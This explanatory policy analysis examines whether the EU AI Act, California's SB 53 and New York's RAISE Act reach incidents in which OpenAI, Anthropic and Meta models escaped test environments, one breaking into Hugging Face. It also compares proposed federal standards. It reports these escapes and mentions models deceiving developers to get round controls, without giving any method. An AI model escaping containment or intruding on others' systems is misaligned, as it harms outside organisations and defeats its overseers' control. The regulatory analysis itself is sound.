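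On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that they could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would mean that the Commission was considering a fine, but it can demand documents or test a model without opening them.

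### Whether the Act covers testing

The break-ins happened during testing, so OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that the EU AI Act does not apply. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". This exclusion is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to Recital 25. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as having entered service.

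An anonymous Commission official took a different view in the same report, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. The official said the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument that somebody should be responsible, but it does not show that any article makes OpenAI responsible. The exclusion in Article 2(8) ends when a company releases a model or puts it into service, and an accidental break-in is neither. The exclusion also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it fits an escape badly, even though breaking into Hugging Face affected the real world.

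Article 55 is a stronger basis for the Commission's reading. It requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would add very little. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report also supports this reading, since the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company could reply that "development" means further work on a model it has already released.

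The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and count later versions built on that run as the same model. This would make it hard for a company testing an upgrade of a released model to claim the exemption. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that the EU AI Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, because Article 2(1) covers systems that companies put into service as well as those they sell. Article 2(6) would still exempt a system whose sole purpose is scientific research. Apollo's reading would cover a company that spends weeks using an unreleased model to write its products' code. It would not cover a test that takes place before the company puts the model to use, which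 is how OpenAI and Anthropic could describe the summer's incidents. Recital 97 also limits the argument by excluding models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights.

The outcome will determine how much of the code the law backs. If the narrow reading is right, a signatory that breaks the code before releasing a model is in much the same position as a company that breaks a summit pledge. The Commission could avoid the issue for now by bringing a case on narrower grounds, such as a late incident report or a misleading answer.

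### Signers, Meta and the limits of four months

Signing the code does not protect a company from investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, and they are likely to be the first companies to face formal proceedings. Meta signed none of it, and no plan for proceedings against Meta has become public, although one of its models also escaped from a test environment.

This does not show that the Commission is harder on signatories, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations and both companies said so publicly, which would attract any regulator. Weak evidence suggests that the Commission favours signatories when there has been no such incident. It promised to work closely with them during the first year, and in August it sent no safety questions to some of the providers it was already talking to. The Chinese companies that received requests probably had not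 signed, which fits the Commission's warning that non-signatories should expect more requests. But the Commission has not published a list of recipients, and Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether it had heard from the Commission, so outsiders cannot yet compare how the Commission treats Meta with how it treats signatories.

Four months is also too short to show whether the threat of a fine changes what companies do. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. At that pace, a first decision on a frontier model would come around the end of 2028. OpenAI tightened its controls after August 2026, but it was also facing lawsuits, resignations and heavy bad publicity.

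The cases so far are in one sense easy, because everybody agrees that a model should not hack a stranger's computers. The code gives companies the most freedom in judging whether a model's risk is acceptable, and the AI Office has not yet publicly challenged a company's judgement that it is. A dispute over a threshold for biological risk would show much more about whether the Office can use the law behind the code.

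### California and New York

California and New York instead require each company to publish a safety framework and hold it to what it has written.

Most duties in California's SB 53 fall on developers that exceed its computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must review their framework every year, publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

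New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies and can write rules, so the state can add detail without a new statute.

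| | EU code under the AI Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Outside experts; companies set most thresholds | Each company |
| Can a company refuse? | Yes, if it meets the Act in another way | No |
| Who sees the framework | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public, apart from redactions |
| Internal use before release | Disputed | Included |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats in New York |
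| Power to recall a model | Yes | No |

The American penalties are tiny for these companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The state laws probably work more through publicity than through fines, because an official finding that a company broke its own safety policy would embarrass it in front of customers and investors.

An early dispute shows how hard such a finding can be. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for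 long periods. The attorney general does not appear to have taken the matter to court.

A company has a good reason to write a rule loosely if a prosecutor will hold the company to it. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. There is no evidence that the law caused the change, but the law did not prevent it, because it requires a company to explain changes that weaken its framework and does not set a minimum standard.

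SB 53 may not have covered the summer's break-ins either. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can count without either, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Others have therefore turned to older laws. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI over Hugging Face under California's computer crime law, a claim OpenAI calls completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to reports listed in Bot Mutiny.

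### Who would write a federal standard

Congress could override both state laws, and the bills before it would have different people write the standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, whoever licenses the private auditors would strongly influence the tests.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would leave more of the standard to companies and the evaluators they choose. It would also override some state laws, although Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than what was already before Congress.

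A 24 September bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would instead give the task to a new public body, a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce with the power to set enforceable standards. Mills reports that penalties could reach $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, the total would exceed California's maximum on the fifth day. A separate House draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, which could remove much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

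By early October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on the Schatz-Warner bill. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.
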